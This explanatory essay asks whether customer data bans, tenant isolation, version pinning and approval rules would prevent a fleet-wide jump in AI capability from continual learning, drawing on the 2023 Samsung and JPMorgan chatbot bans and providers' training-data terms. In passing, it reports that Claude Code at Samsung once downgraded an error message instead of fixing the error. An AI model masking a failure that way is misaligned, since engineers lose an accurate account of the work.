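# Customer data isolation and staged updates as limits on fleet-wide AI learning

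## The predicted jump and the case against it

A company that sells access to an AI model runs many copies of it at once for mostly unrelated customers. All the running copies of one provider's model, across all its customers, make up a fleet. These copies generally do not improve by doing their work, but some writers expect this to change. They think that once the copies can learn on the job and share what they learn, there could be a fleet-wide jump, a large gain in capability that reaches most of a fleet within days or weeks. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made the main argument for this in a widely read essay.

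The objection is based on how businesses buy software. Many corporate customers forbid their supplier to train on their data, keep their systems separate from other customers' systems, stay on a version they have already tested, and take updates late. Privacy law and approval rules add further delays. On this view, AI systems would never build up a large shared pool of experience, and they would not all improve in the same week.

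### One set of weights, many customers

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 explainer from Transformer, describes them as the strengths of the connections between artificial neurons. They start out random, and training adjusts them until the model responds usefully to people's input. The weights store what the model has learned, and the provider stops changing them when training ends.

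The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and notes that the freeze is easy to miss. When a user tells the model it has made a mistake, the weights don't change. Providers do collect feedback and train better versions, but they release each one separately.

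A provider might sell an accounting agent to 1,000 firms. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, and this one matches invoices to payments, chases missing receipts and closes the books at the end of the month. Every firm's requests go to copies of the same weights. The only difference between firms is the text sent with each request, which includes the firm's instructions, its ledgers and the conversation so far. The amount of text the model can take in at a time is limited by its context window. When the session ends, the model no longer has that text, and its weights are unchanged.

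Sharing one set of weights among many users makes economic sense because a chip holding those weights works efficiently only when it serves many requests at once. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel puts the efficient number above 2,400 simultaneous streams of text for a large model like DeepSeek V3. By his rough estimate, one person running a private set of weights might use computing power a hundred times less efficiently, or worse.

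Many products seem to remember their users because they keep notes. At one of the 1,000 firms, the agent might keep a file recording that the northern branch books fuel under travel, and the surrounding software puts that file back into the context window at the start of the next session. Retrieval works similarly, with the software searching a store of documents and adding whatever looks relevant to the context. Neither method changes the weights. One advantage is that somebody can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a bad lesson from weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out.

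### What continual learning would add

Continual learning is improvement from experience after deployment that lasts beyond a single session. Writers disagree about which changes count. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* includes stored memories and instructions the system revises itself, as well as changes to the weights, as long as real use makes the system durably better. The Oxford group counts only changes to the weights.

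Patel and Zvi Mowshowitz disagree about whether written notes can pass on a skill. Patel thinks they mostly can't. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and gives written advice to the next, who has never touched the instrument. No amount of advice would produce a player. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is less sure. A model can read hundreds of thousands of words of advice at once, write itself new tools, and return to the same starting point any number of times, none of which a music student can do. For preferences and house style, which make up much of what Patel complained about, Mowshowitz expects curated examples and light retraining to be enough.

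Storage is a harder problem for notes and long contexts. A year later, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel calculated how much Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, stores per token (a word or a piece of one). Each token adds 320 kilobytes to the model's working memory during a session, while training leaves about 0.075 bits per token in the weights, some 35 million times less. An accounting agent can hold a day of ledgers in working memory, but holding years of them for every firm would be far too expensive. At some point the experience has to be compressed, and Patel argues that compression is itself useful because it forces the model to extract general lessons and discard detail.

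Training a model's weights on new experience tends to overwrite old knowledge, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer it is no less of a problem in large ones. Developers work around it by mixing old material in with the new, or by leaving the original weights alone and training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises the model. Adapters take little compute to train and suit modest changes, but they work less well when the model has to learn a large new skill.

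One candidate for a fuller solution is on-policy self-distillation. Suppose the accounting agent has spent a week at a firm, has everything from that week in its context window, and now predicts well what to do next. The provider treats this experienced version as a teacher and the base model without the week's context as a student, then trains the student to match the teacher's predictions. If that works, the student behaves as though it had the week's experience. Patel sees two advantages in this method. Nobody needs to score success or failure, and the student gets a correction at every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) provides a single score for the whole task.

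Even so, today's weight updates need a lot of examples. A month of one firm's bookkeeping may be enough to train a new employee but far too little to retrain a model. That is why, as Patel notes, products that learn from live use have had to learn the same narrow thing from a very large number of users.

In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was evidence that continual learning was an easier problem than it looked, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The publication Transformer reported both forecasts, along with new designs from Google. One of these, Nested Learning, has some layers that change quickly to take in new information and others that change slowly. Its test model had at most 1.3 billion weights, which is very small by commercial standards, and Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on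 the subject, thought the design only reduced forgetting a little.

In the autumn of 2026, people in the field still spoke of continual learning as a future development. In September, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason that superintelligence might fail to arrive by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, named unsolved continual learning together with a failure of models to generalise, though he thought such a failure unlikely. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company called Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously, and in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Sutton is describing his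 own project, however, and it is still some way from a product that 1,000 firms could buy.

### Patel's argument

Patel's 2025 essay largely argues for patience. He says big companies have not reorganised themselves around language models mainly because the models can't build up experience the way an employee does, rather than because management is stodgy. If progress had stopped in June 2025, he would have expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear.

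By the same reasoning, Patel expects a dramatic change once the obstacle is gone. Copies of a model would work throughout the economy, each learning its job roughly as a person does. A human bookkeeper can learn from another bookkeeper's mistakes only if somebody writes them down or teaches them. But models, Patel argues, could "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies", so a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the world at once. It might then quite quickly become a superintelligence in practical terms, with no further improvement in the underlying algorithms.

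Patel calls the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI capability grows very fast because each advance speeds up the next. Most accounts place it inside a laboratory, where models design better models. Patel's version relies instead on models learning from ordinary paid work, so the terms on which customers buy that work could matter a great deal. They would have no bearing on a laboratory version, since an AI company's contract with an accounting firm doesn't affect what its models do in its own research department.

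Despite the word "explosion", Patel expected plenty of warning before a company solved continual learning. Laboratories have reason to release things early, so he thought a broken version would come first. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human.

Mowshowitz reprints two differing replies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of the scenario *AI 2027*, put even odds on the end of 2028 because he expects AI to be speeding up AI research by then. But he describes a gradual path, with extra training on recent data every week, then every day, and a growing share of that data coming from real work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepted that on-the-job learning could lead quickly to superintelligence, but cautioned that learning from few examples might take so much computing power that the process would be slower.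 Neither discussed whether customers would allow this kind of learning.

By June 2026 Patel had a more concrete picture. He wrote that serving users takes between 30 and 50 per cent of a laboratory's computing power and at present teaches the model almost nothing. In his sketch of late 2027, an agent works alongside someone for a week and gets a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the base model absorbs what the agent learned, so every user gets a model that has improved through its work with all the others. The sketch does not address firms that give a thumbs up but would rather their competitors did not benefit.

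### Three events under one name

Discussions of a fleet-wide learning upgrade conflate three things that could happen separately, in different years, and to different customers. The example of the accounting agent makes them easier to distinguish.

**Shipping a learning algorithm.** A learning algorithm is the method a model uses to turn experience into lasting improvement, as distinct from what it learns with that method. If the provider perfects one and sends it to all 1,000 firms, no copy of the agent immediately knows more about accounting, but every copy gains the ability to improve. That ability may be the most valuable thing the provider ever ships. Self-distillation is one such method, and a provider could in principle develop and test it on public records, invented ledgers and its own staff's work, without looking at any customer's books.

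**Siloed learning.** From Tuesday each agent starts learning at its own firm, and the results stay there, perhaps as an adapter that only that firm uses. After six months there are 1,000 different agents. One has learned which suppliers send duplicate invoices, and another has learned how a particular finance director wants accruals explained. Each is much better at its own job, and the fleet as a whole may have improved a great deal. But learning separately is wasteful, because if a tax portal rejects forms for some obscure reason, all 1,000 agents have to discover it themselves.

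In pooled learning, the provider merges what the agents learned at different firms into one shared model. It could gather the session records for a common training run, or leave the records where they are and combine only the changes to the weights. Patel acknowledges that merging many separately updated models may be technically harder than updating one user's, but expects researchers to manage it in time. An agent confined to one firm closes the books 12 times a year, so it would need more than 80 years to match the 1,000 closings a pooled model would see in its first month. Many of those closings would teach the same lesson, so the benefit grows more slowly than the count, but a new customer could still start with an agent that had seen almost every kind of closing.

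Patel's claim about one AI learning every job assumes pooled learning. Yet his own 2026 essay holds that much of what matters on the job is specific to a company (how its departments fit together, what usually goes wrong there) and does not fit into a shared training run. That favors keeping each company's learning separate. But present methods need many examples, and a single firm may not generate enough of them, which favors pooling. Which consideration is stronger will depend on how efficient learning algorithms become, and that cannot be determined from contract terms.

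The institutional brakes also affect the three events unevenly. Data bans are contract terms that forbid the provider to train on a customer's data. Tenant isolation technically separates customers who share a provider's infrastructure, so that none can reach another's data. Version pinning means a customer chooses to stay on one snapshot, a fixed version of the model usually labeled with a date, until the customer switches or the provider retires it. Approval rules require someone, often a regulator, to clear a changed system before anyone uses it.

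| Brake | Shipping the algorithm | Siloed learning | Pooled learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data bans | No effect if the provider developed it without customer data | Matter only if the ban covers training for the customer's own benefit | Block it for that customer |
| Tenant isolation | No effect | Compatible; keeps the results in place | Blocks it unless the customer lets something out |
| Privacy law | Can hold up a launch | Applies where the work contains personal data | Applies, with more parties involved |
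| Version pinning | Delays it | Conflicts with it, since the agent keeps changing | Delays delivery of the merged model |
| Approval rules | Can delay it | May require clearance for repeated changes | Can delay delivery of the merged model |

Data bans and isolation mainly limit pooling. A firm with the strictest possible ban could still receive the learning algorithm at the same time as everyone else. Pinning and approval can delay an improvement whether or not any customer's data went into it.

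### The objection in four premises

Set out as an argument, the case against a fleet-wide jump looks like this:

1. The gain depends on pooled customer data.
2. The customers with the most valuable work refuse to share it.
3. Updates reach customers at different times.
4. Providers have no commercially attractive way round these obstacles.

Therefore a simultaneous jump across the fleet is implausible.

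The argument depends more on the premise about pooled data than it appears to. If a good learning algorithm makes each accounting agent far better within weeks using only its own firm's books, the fleet improves greatly without any pooling, and the refusals in the next premise don't prevent this. The same holds if the provider can get equivalent experience elsewhere, such as from consumers or simulated companies.

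Even a small number of refusals could matter if the firms that refuse have the most valuable data. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 firms let the provider train on their books. If the other 100 are the ones with foreign subsidiaries, disputed tax positions and complicated mergers, the pool may be large and still lack what would have made the model exceptional. Firms have good reason to refuse, since an agent that learns what discount one firm gets from a supplier might, after pooling, reveal some trace of it to a rival. Judging the effect of opt-outs therefore requires knowing what kind of work those customers do, as well as how many there are.

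The premise about timing is separate from both. Even if every firm shared everything and the merged model were superb, some firms would switch to it the same day and others would wait for the year-end audit to finish. These delays would spread out the gain without making it smaller, and whether there was still a jump would depend on how long they lasted. The prediction would more or less hold if the last firm switched two weeks after the first, but not if it switched two years later.

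The provider has strong reasons to want the data and the quick updates, so it could offer the 100 reluctant firms a discount or a better agent in exchange for permission to train on their data. Patel predicted in August 2026 that laboratories would do both, and that they might withhold their best models from any company that refused. The objection holds only if such offers fail or cost the provider more than the data are worth.

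## Company bans on chatbots in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022 as a free website, so people could use it at work without any agreement between their employer and OpenAI. By January 2023 it had about 100 million monthly users, according to a UBS estimate reported by CNN (2023). Some users were pasting in their employers' code and documents, and large companies soon began to restrict its use. These restrictions are an early test of the premise that customers with valuable work refuse to share it, and enough time has passed to see how long they lasted.

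### What happened at Samsung

In early 2023, Samsung Electronics blocked ChatGPT at its workplaces because it feared leaks. Its chip division, Device Solutions, lifted the block on 11 March so that staff could keep up with the technology, and told them not to enter private information. The division then had three leaks in less than 20 days, according to *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT* (Jeong, 2023), a report for Economist Korea.

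One employee was getting errors from a program that downloads measurement data from a chip plant's database, so they copied all of its source code into ChatGPT and asked for a fix. Another pasted in code for tracking yield (the share of chips that work) and finding defective equipment, and asked ChatGPT to optimize it. A third recorded a meeting on a smartphone and transcribed it with an app so that ChatGPT could write the minutes. All three tasks were ordinary, and ChatGPT couldn't have done them without seeing the confidential material.

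Samsung's first response was fairly mild. It limited each question to 1,024 bytes, or about 1,000 characters of code, which is too little for most whole programs. It also investigated the employees, considered building its own AI service, and warned that it might block ChatGPT again after another leak.

The ban that made headlines came about a month later and applied to the other division, DX. Kim (2023), in *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*, reports that Samsung notified DX staff on Friday 28 April. Carrier Management (2023), which carried Bloomberg's account of the memo, dates it to the following Monday. Jeong's article shows that DX had not opened ChatGPT to its staff in March. The ban therefore seems to have confirmed and widened an existing block in a division that had not reported a leak.

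Samsung's memo covered generative AI tools in general, including Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing. Employees could not use them on company computers, tablets or phones, or on the internal network. They could use the tools on their own devices, as long as they entered no company information or personal data that might reveal Samsung's intellectual property. Anyone who broke the rules risked dismissal. Samsung said the restriction would last only until it had a secure way for staff to use the tools. In an April survey of its employees, 65 per cent of respondents considered such tools a security risk.

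### Limits that newspapers called bans

Other companies' restrictions were often looser than the headlines suggested. In January 2023, Amazon told employees not to share confidential information with ChatGPT, according to Rockland Daily's *Chase Latest Organization to Restrict Use Of ChatGPT by Staff*. The rule still allowed them to use the chatbot for anything else.

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, went further in February and restricted ChatGPT for staff worldwide. CBS News' *JPMorgan Chase bars employees from using ChatGPT* and Estrada's *A major bank has banned ChatGPT* (2023) both describe a ban in their headlines, although the articles also describe a restriction. The bank declined to comment, so the public account of its reasons came from an unnamed person. That person told reporters that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that it followed the bank's normal controls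 on outside software. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan reins in workers' use of ChatGPT* (2023) also reported this.

Banks had a reason to be strict about unapproved software. According to Finextra, JPMorgan was one of several banks that had just paid large fines because employees used WhatsApp to message clients. Such a bank might have restricted any popular new messaging tool, whether or not the tool learned from its users.

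Bank of America and Citigroup also banned or restricted ChatGPT in February, according to Carrier Management, which does not specify which bank did which. This makes it hard to count how many large companies had a full ban. A warning about confidential data keeps some material away from the provider, while a full ban also stops the company from using the model.

### What the companies feared

The companies had three fears, only one of which was about AI learning. Samsung's immediate complaint was that anything employees typed into ChatGPT was stored on an outside server, and Samsung had no way to get it back. Rappler reported after the leaks that OpenAI said it was "not able to delete specific prompts".

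OpenAI employees could also have read Samsung's code. Jeong reports that they checked what users entered and that the company used it as training data. OpenAI told users not to enter sensitive information. Nobody reported that a reviewer had read or misused any of the three entries.

The remaining fear was that a model might learn one company's secrets and repeat them to another. This was possible in principle, because OpenAI used prompts to improve its models unless users opted out, but the evidence that it had happened was weak. Amazon issued its warning after seeing ChatGPT answers that seemed to resemble internal material. ChatGPT had learned mostly from text written before 2022, so Amazon employees' recent prompts were an unlikely source. Public documents or a good guess could equally explain the resemblance.

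In March 2023, a software bug showed parts of some ChatGPT users' conversations to other users, as Cloudflare recounts. This could have happened even if OpenAI had never trained on users' prompts. The bug gave companies good reason to distrust the service, but it provided no evidence about whether models leak their training data.

How much the 2023 bans count as evidence against pooled learning depends on the companies' reasons for them. A company worried about storage or human review might have accepted the product once the provider promised to delete its data and limit who could read it. Only the fear that the model would repeat a company's data to other users is an objection to pooling itself. The memos mixed all three concerns, so a ban alone does not show whether the company would have shared data with a provider it trusted.

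### Employees who used chatbots anyway

Restrictions work only if employees follow them, and by early 2023 many employees had already tried ChatGPT at work. Cyberhaven, which sells software for detecting data leaks, found that 8.2 per cent of employees had used it at work as of 21 March, and 6.5 per cent had pasted company data into it, according to Rappler. By those figures, about four in five of those users had given it company data.

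Cyberhaven has a commercial interest in making leaks look common. Its figures show how readily people shared company data, but not how many defied a ban, because they don't separate companies that banned ChatGPT from those that allowed it. Samsung's three leaks don't show employees defying a ban either, since the chip division had allowed ChatGPT by then and its employees ignored the instruction about what to enter.

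Samsung could block ChatGPT on its own network, but it could only ask employees to be careful on their personal phones. A ban like this probably stops most large uploads from company computers but misses some of what employees type at home. OpenAI would therefore still receive a small amount of data from a company that officially shares none, and could train on it under the consumer settings of the time.

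### How long the restrictions lasted

JPMorgan gave employees an approved alternative 17 months after the restriction. In July 2024 the bank announced LLM Suite, its own version of ChatGPT, in an internal memo to "many" employees in its asset and wealth management division, according to Bloomberg (2024). NBC DFW's *JPMorgan Chase is giving its employees an AI assistant* reported that by August more than 60,000 people were using it for tasks such as writing emails and reports. JPMorganChase says the number reached 200,000 within eight months of the launch, which would be roughly spring 2025, about two years after the restriction. According to Piepszak (2026), in *Letter to Shareholders*, the bank had more than 320,000 employees by April 2026 and had recently added an AI agent that could take actions for them across the firm.

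Teresa Heitsenrether, the bank's chief data and analytics officer, gave a different reason for the original restriction from the one reported in 2023. InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan is joining Wall Street's AI productivity war* reports her saying that the bank's data set it apart from competitors and that "we don't want it being used to train the model". She added that the bank had set up LLM Suite so that it could use the model while keeping its data protected. JPMorgan was therefore now willing to use OpenAI's model but still objected to its data being used for training.

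Samsung took much longer to allow outside services. Nam (2026) reports in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* that DX employees gained official access to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini Enterprise and Anthropic's Claude on 12 June 2026. That was a little over 37 months after the April 2023 memo, which had followed an earlier block.

DX had in-house AI for part of that time. Samsung built its own models, called Gauss, and in December 2023 launched a coding assistant, code.i. By November 2024 about 60 per cent of the division's software developers were using it, according to Samsung. These developers had therefore gone about eight months without an approved coding assistant, though they still lacked the leading outside models. The Korea Times (2024) describes the in-house work as an attempt to meet employees' growing demand for AI agents.

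The chip division, where the leaks had happened, was slower than DX to set a date for outside services and still had no final schedule on 11 June 2026. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced an agreement to provide ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to all Samsung Electronics staff in Korea and all DX staff worldwide. The agreement covers chip workers in Korea but apparently not those abroad.

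OpenAI did not say how many people this was. The Chinese outlet 快科技, in *OpenAI拿下史上最大企业订单 三星12万员工全面接入ChatGPT* (2026), put the number at more than 120,000, about 46 per cent of the roughly 262,000 people Samsung employed at the end of 2024. Yang reports in *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation* that in September the head of OpenAI Korea called Samsung's ChatGPT deployment one of the largest in the world.

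By August 2026 one of Samsung's chip businesses, System LSI, was also using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in chip development with official approval. Three years earlier, a chip engineer's request for debugging help had become a disciplinary matter at Samsung. TechRadar's *Samsung thinks Claude Code can help it boost chip design* reports that Claude Code apparently shortened some work but also made serious mistakes, once downgrading an error message instead of fixing the error.

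### What lifted them

JPMorgan and Samsung both had commercial reasons to change their minds. JPMorgan says employee demand helped drive LLM Suite's growth, and its rival Morgan Stanley had already given financial advisers tools built on OpenAI's models. *이재용 "조직 송두리째 바꿔라"… 삼성 AI 전면 도입* (조, 2026) reports that all 67 of Samsung's Korean affiliates began adopting AI throughout their work on 9 June, on the orders of chairman Lee Jae-yong. *챗GPT도 써라"···삼성, AI 혁신 뒤 숨은 위기의식* (신, 2026) connects the change to tougher competition in contract chipmaking and in the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

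Samsung still cared about security, but by then it could buy a product designed to provide it. *삼성전자, 외부 생성형 AI 도입..."AX 본격화* (이, 2026) reports that about 2,500 employees tested candidate services before the June opening. OpenAI's announcement lists data protection, access management and security controls among the features of ChatGPT Enterprise, and its standard business terms exclude customer data from training by default. Both companies could get the model without letting OpenAI pool their data, so the end of these bans is not evidence that customers will eventually agree to pooling.

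The delays of 17 and 37 months are much longer than the days or weeks of a fleet-wide jump. But they come from only two companies, both dealing with a new kind of supplier for the first time. In 2023 they had to work out the risks, choose or build a product, and agree on terms. An existing customer receiving a better model from the same provider can skip much of this.

JPMorgan planned for that situation. Derek Waldron, its chief analytics officer, told American Banker in *How JPMorganChase democratized employee access to gen AI* that his team began by asking how the bank would use a superintelligent model if models kept improving until one became available. The bank also wanted to avoid depending on a single model provider, so it made LLM Suite a portal to outside models. Connecting a better model to the portal should take much less than 17 months, unless the bank's own testing or a dispute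 over terms delays it. Such disputes still happen, and in 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir imposed new restrictions over how long Anthropic keeps data.

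## Which customers' data may be used for training

By 2026 any company could get the kind of terms that JPMorgan and Samsung had wanted by opening a business account. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train by default on what business customers send or on the answers those customers receive. Both companies may train on conversations with individual users, free or paying, unless the user turns the setting off. Most major chatbots treat consumers this way, according to *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026).

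Whether customer data may be used for training depends more on the type of account than on how sensitive the data is. OpenAI may train on a client's ledger that a bookkeeper pastes into a personal ChatGPT account, but not on the same ledger sent from the firm's ChatGPT Enterprise account. In 2023, Samsung engineers entered company data through the consumer website, where it could be used for training. On 1 March, ten days before Samsung's chip division unblocked ChatGPT, OpenAI had stopped training on data sent through its API (the interface that lets a company's own software call the model) unless the customer opted in, but that change didn't cover the consumer website.

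OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains which of its products' data may currently be used for training. Anthropic has two help pages titled *Is my data used for model training?*, one for consumers and one for businesses, and gives its consumer retention periods in *How long do you store my data?*. The table below also covers Copilot, the coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, and Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. Fried (2026) describes Muse's settings in *Meta's new motto*. Zero data retention is a provider's commitment not to store prompts or outputs after processing a request.

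| Provider or source | Plan | Trains by default? | Retention and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT for individuals | Yes, unless the user opts out | Opting out covers new conversations only; Temporary Chats stay out of training |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu | No, unless the customer opts in | Enterprise and Edu customers control how long OpenAI keeps their data |
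| OpenAI | API | No, unless the customer opts in | Logs for detecting abuse normally last up to 30 days; approved customers can get zero data retention |
| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes, unless the user declines | Up to 5 years with training on, 30 days with it off; up to 2 years for chats flagged as breaking the rules |
| Anthropic | Claude Team, Enterprise and API | No, unless the customer opts in or sends feedback | Up to 5 years for chats that a user rates |
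| GitHub | Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Yes, unless the user opts out | Code in repositories that a company owns stays out |
| GitHub | Copilot Business and Enterprise | No | GitHub's 2026 change does not affect these plans |
| Fried, on Meta | Muse | Yes, unless the user opts out | Meta has promised a mode in which it cannot see the data |

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Until the summer of 2025, Anthropic trained on a consumer's chats only if that person had opted in. It announced a change to this policy in late August, in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). The change covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code sessions from those accounts. It does not apply to Claude for Work, the government and education versions, or the API, including API access bought through Amazon's or Google's cloud.

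Existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October to decide whether to allow training on their data. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* shows that the company had first set the change for 28 September. After the deadline, users had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic described this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, called it a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new policy allowed training unless the user disabled it. Wheeler's description is probably the better guide to how much data Anthropic would collect, since many people keep the default setting.

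The longer retention period may matter as much as the new default. For somebody who uses Claude steadily, five years of chats is about 60 times as much material as 30 days. A coding session from October 2025 could still be in storage in 2030, so Anthropic could also train on it with a method invented after the session.

If a user turns off the setting that allows training on their chats, Anthropic leaves both their old and new chats out of later training. The old chats remain in any training run already under way, and finished models retain what they learned from them. If Anthropic's systems flag a chat for safety review, Anthropic may use it to train the models its safety team relies on, even if the user has declined training.

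Anthropic opened its consumer data to training in about six weeks and did not change its business terms. It told users that their data would lead to better models "for all users", which includes companies, since they use the same models. A company that forbids training on its own financial records therefore still benefits from what Claude learns from freelancers' coding sessions.

### Coding assistants and personal agents

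On 24 April 2026, GitHub began training on data from individual Copilot users unless they opted out. The data include what users type, which suggestions they accept or change, the surrounding code, and the file names and structure of their repositories (where programmers store a project's code). GitHub may share the data with Microsoft but not with outside model providers. Students and teachers who get Copilot Pro free are exempt, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out*.

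GitHub says it does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning in storage. But Copilot has to read private code to help with it, and GitHub can then use that code for training. Some institutions responded by telling staff which plan to use. WSU's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* requires people at the university to use its Business or Enterprise licenses when they use Copilot on university code, unless they have written approval in advance for a personal plan and switch training off.

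GitHub already had some evidence that this kind of data helps. Over the previous year it had trained on Microsoft employees' use of Copilot, and it reports that users then accepted more of the suggestions in several programming languages, though it didn't publish the size of the increase. This counts against the premise that providers have no attractive alternative when customers refuse to let them train on their data. Microsoft employs many programmers, so GitHub could get professional coding data without asking customers. An AI company would find it much harder to do the same for bookkeeping, because it employs few bookkeepers.

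Meta's Muse handles errands such as shopping and canceling subscriptions, and it reads users' email and messages to do so. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, in effect a separate computer in Meta's cloud. TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) quotes the agent's internal instructions, including the line "Muse agents across many VMs [virtual machines] teach each other through shared lessons". The instructions tell agents to remove names and other identifying details before sharing a lesson. A lesson might describe when a nudge is most likely to persuade someone. A Meta spokesperson told TIME that the company uses these lessons to improve the product as a whole and does not pass them directly from one user's machine to another's.

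This is closer to Patel's pooled learning than anything in the business products, but it may still fall well short of it. TIME does not report that the lessons change the model's weights, and Meta could be using them only to rewrite the instructions that every agent receives.

OpenAI's competing agents, Dots, also each have their own computer, according to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). OpenAI's policy on training with individuals' data dates from March 2026, about six months before Dots launched, but it covers services "such as ChatGPT, Sora, and Operator", so the consumer default probably extends to Dots.

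The size of the consumer pool depends on how many people opt out. The announcements from Anthropic and GitHub don't include opt-out rates or the share of usage that comes from individuals rather than businesses. But even a high opt-out rate could leave plenty of data. TIME put Muse at 4 million users in early October 2026, so if half of them had turned training off, Meta could still learn from the other 2 million. That is probably enough for everyday tasks, but it would help little with work that people rarely do outside a company, such as closing the books of a group with foreign subsidiaries.

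### How business data can still reach training

Business data gets into training most easily through the feedback button. When an employee clicks thumbs up or thumbs down in a Claude business product, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Documents that Claude reads through a connector, such as a link to Google Drive, are not included unless somebody has copied their text into the chat. The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can disable the button. By clicking it, an employee already gives a permission similar to the thumbs up in Patel's sketch of late 2027, but only for one conversation and with no promise that the model will learn from it.

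A company can also opt in. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide that Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content", but a customer can waive this by joining the Development Partner Program. According to Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program*, an administrator signs up the whole organization, and Anthropic then receives its Claude Code sessions if they run through Anthropic's own API. Everyone in the organization is supposed to be told. Anthropic keeps the data for up to two years, even if the organization leaves the program sooner.

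Customers with zero data retention can't join, and those who pay by invoice have to ask their account manager whether they are eligible. Large companies often pay by invoice and cautious ones often want zero retention, so the program probably attracts mostly small software teams. That would fit the objection's premise that the customers with the most valuable work stay out. An accounting agent's sessions wouldn't currently qualify. However, the clause in Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allows training on any data a participating customer submits, so Anthropic could extend the program to accounting without broadening the clause.

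Developers can share data with OpenAI through a setting in the API dashboard, as *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* explains. They can also share data by giving feedback in the Playground, a page for trying out models.

Companies may be less aware of the terms they have accepted from their other software suppliers. Many contracts contain clauses, worded before generative AI existed, that let a supplier use customer data to "improve" or "enhance" its products. According to PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026), such a clause can cover AI training unless the customer has negotiated a limit. An accounting firm might have a strict agreement with Anthropic while its invoicing software supplier can train a model on the same invoices.

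PYMNTS cites data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts, in which 92 per cent of AI contracts claimed more rights over data than the supplier needed to deliver the service, compared with a market average of 63 per cent. The extra rights could cover something as ordinary as usage statistics, so the data doesn't show how many suppliers train on customer data. The US Federal Trade Commission warned in 2024 that quietly changing existing privacy commitments to allow AI training could be unfair or deceptive, and European law also limits the use of data for a new purpose.

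### Metadata and data without names

Promises not to train on customer data usually apply to content, meaning what the customer sends and what the model returns. Providers also collect metadata about how customers use the service. OpenAI uses the term "system data" for account details, usage statistics, billing information and similar records that contain no customer content. For an accounting agent, these records might show that sessions get longer at the end of the month or that requests to one tax portal keep failing. The provider could use them to find where the agent has trouble, but it would need the content to learn how a good bookkeeper handles those problems.

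The line between customer data and system data isn't always obvious. OpenAI's system data category includes the schemas that customers write to specify the form of an answer, such as a list of fields to extract from an invoice. These schemas can reveal what a company considers worth recording. OpenAI uses this category to decide what it may store outside a customer's chosen region, but its promise not to train covers all "data sent to the OpenAI API", so schemas are probably off limits for training.

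De-identifying data, which means removing names and other identifying details, helps protect privacy but does much less to protect trade secrets. Brown (2026), in *Customer data for AI use*, gives the example of a manufacturer that lets an AI supplier use 20 years of equipment-failure records. The supplier deletes employees' names, customer identifiers and serial numbers, but the records still show which combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history means a machine will fail in three weeks. A competitor would find that pattern far more useful than the deleted details or the date of a single failure.

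If a supplier trains a shared model on one manufacturer's records, a competitor that uses the model may get better warnings about its own machines without seeing those records. Brown calls this a "knowledge leak". Deleting the records when the manufacturer's contract ends wouldn't necessarily undo the leak, because the model has already learned from them.

Pooled learning creates a conflict of interest that better anonymization won't resolve, because it depends on general lessons rather than names, and those lessons are often what the manufacturer most wants to keep from its competitors. But a firm loses little if a rival's agent learns how to fill in a badly designed tax form, so a customer might agree to share some kinds of work and not others.

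Providers can also try to buy the kind of data their customers won't share. Brown points to a proposed deal in which Google would buy de-identified business data from Spirit Airlines for a reported $10 million. The data include years of internal communications and operating records, which Google has said could be useful for training AI models. A competing airline would probably never have agreed to such a sale, because it would want to protect that knowledge. One airline's archive can't replace live experience from thousands of customers, but it gives a provider some access to work that normally stays inside a company.

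### What tenant isolation enforces

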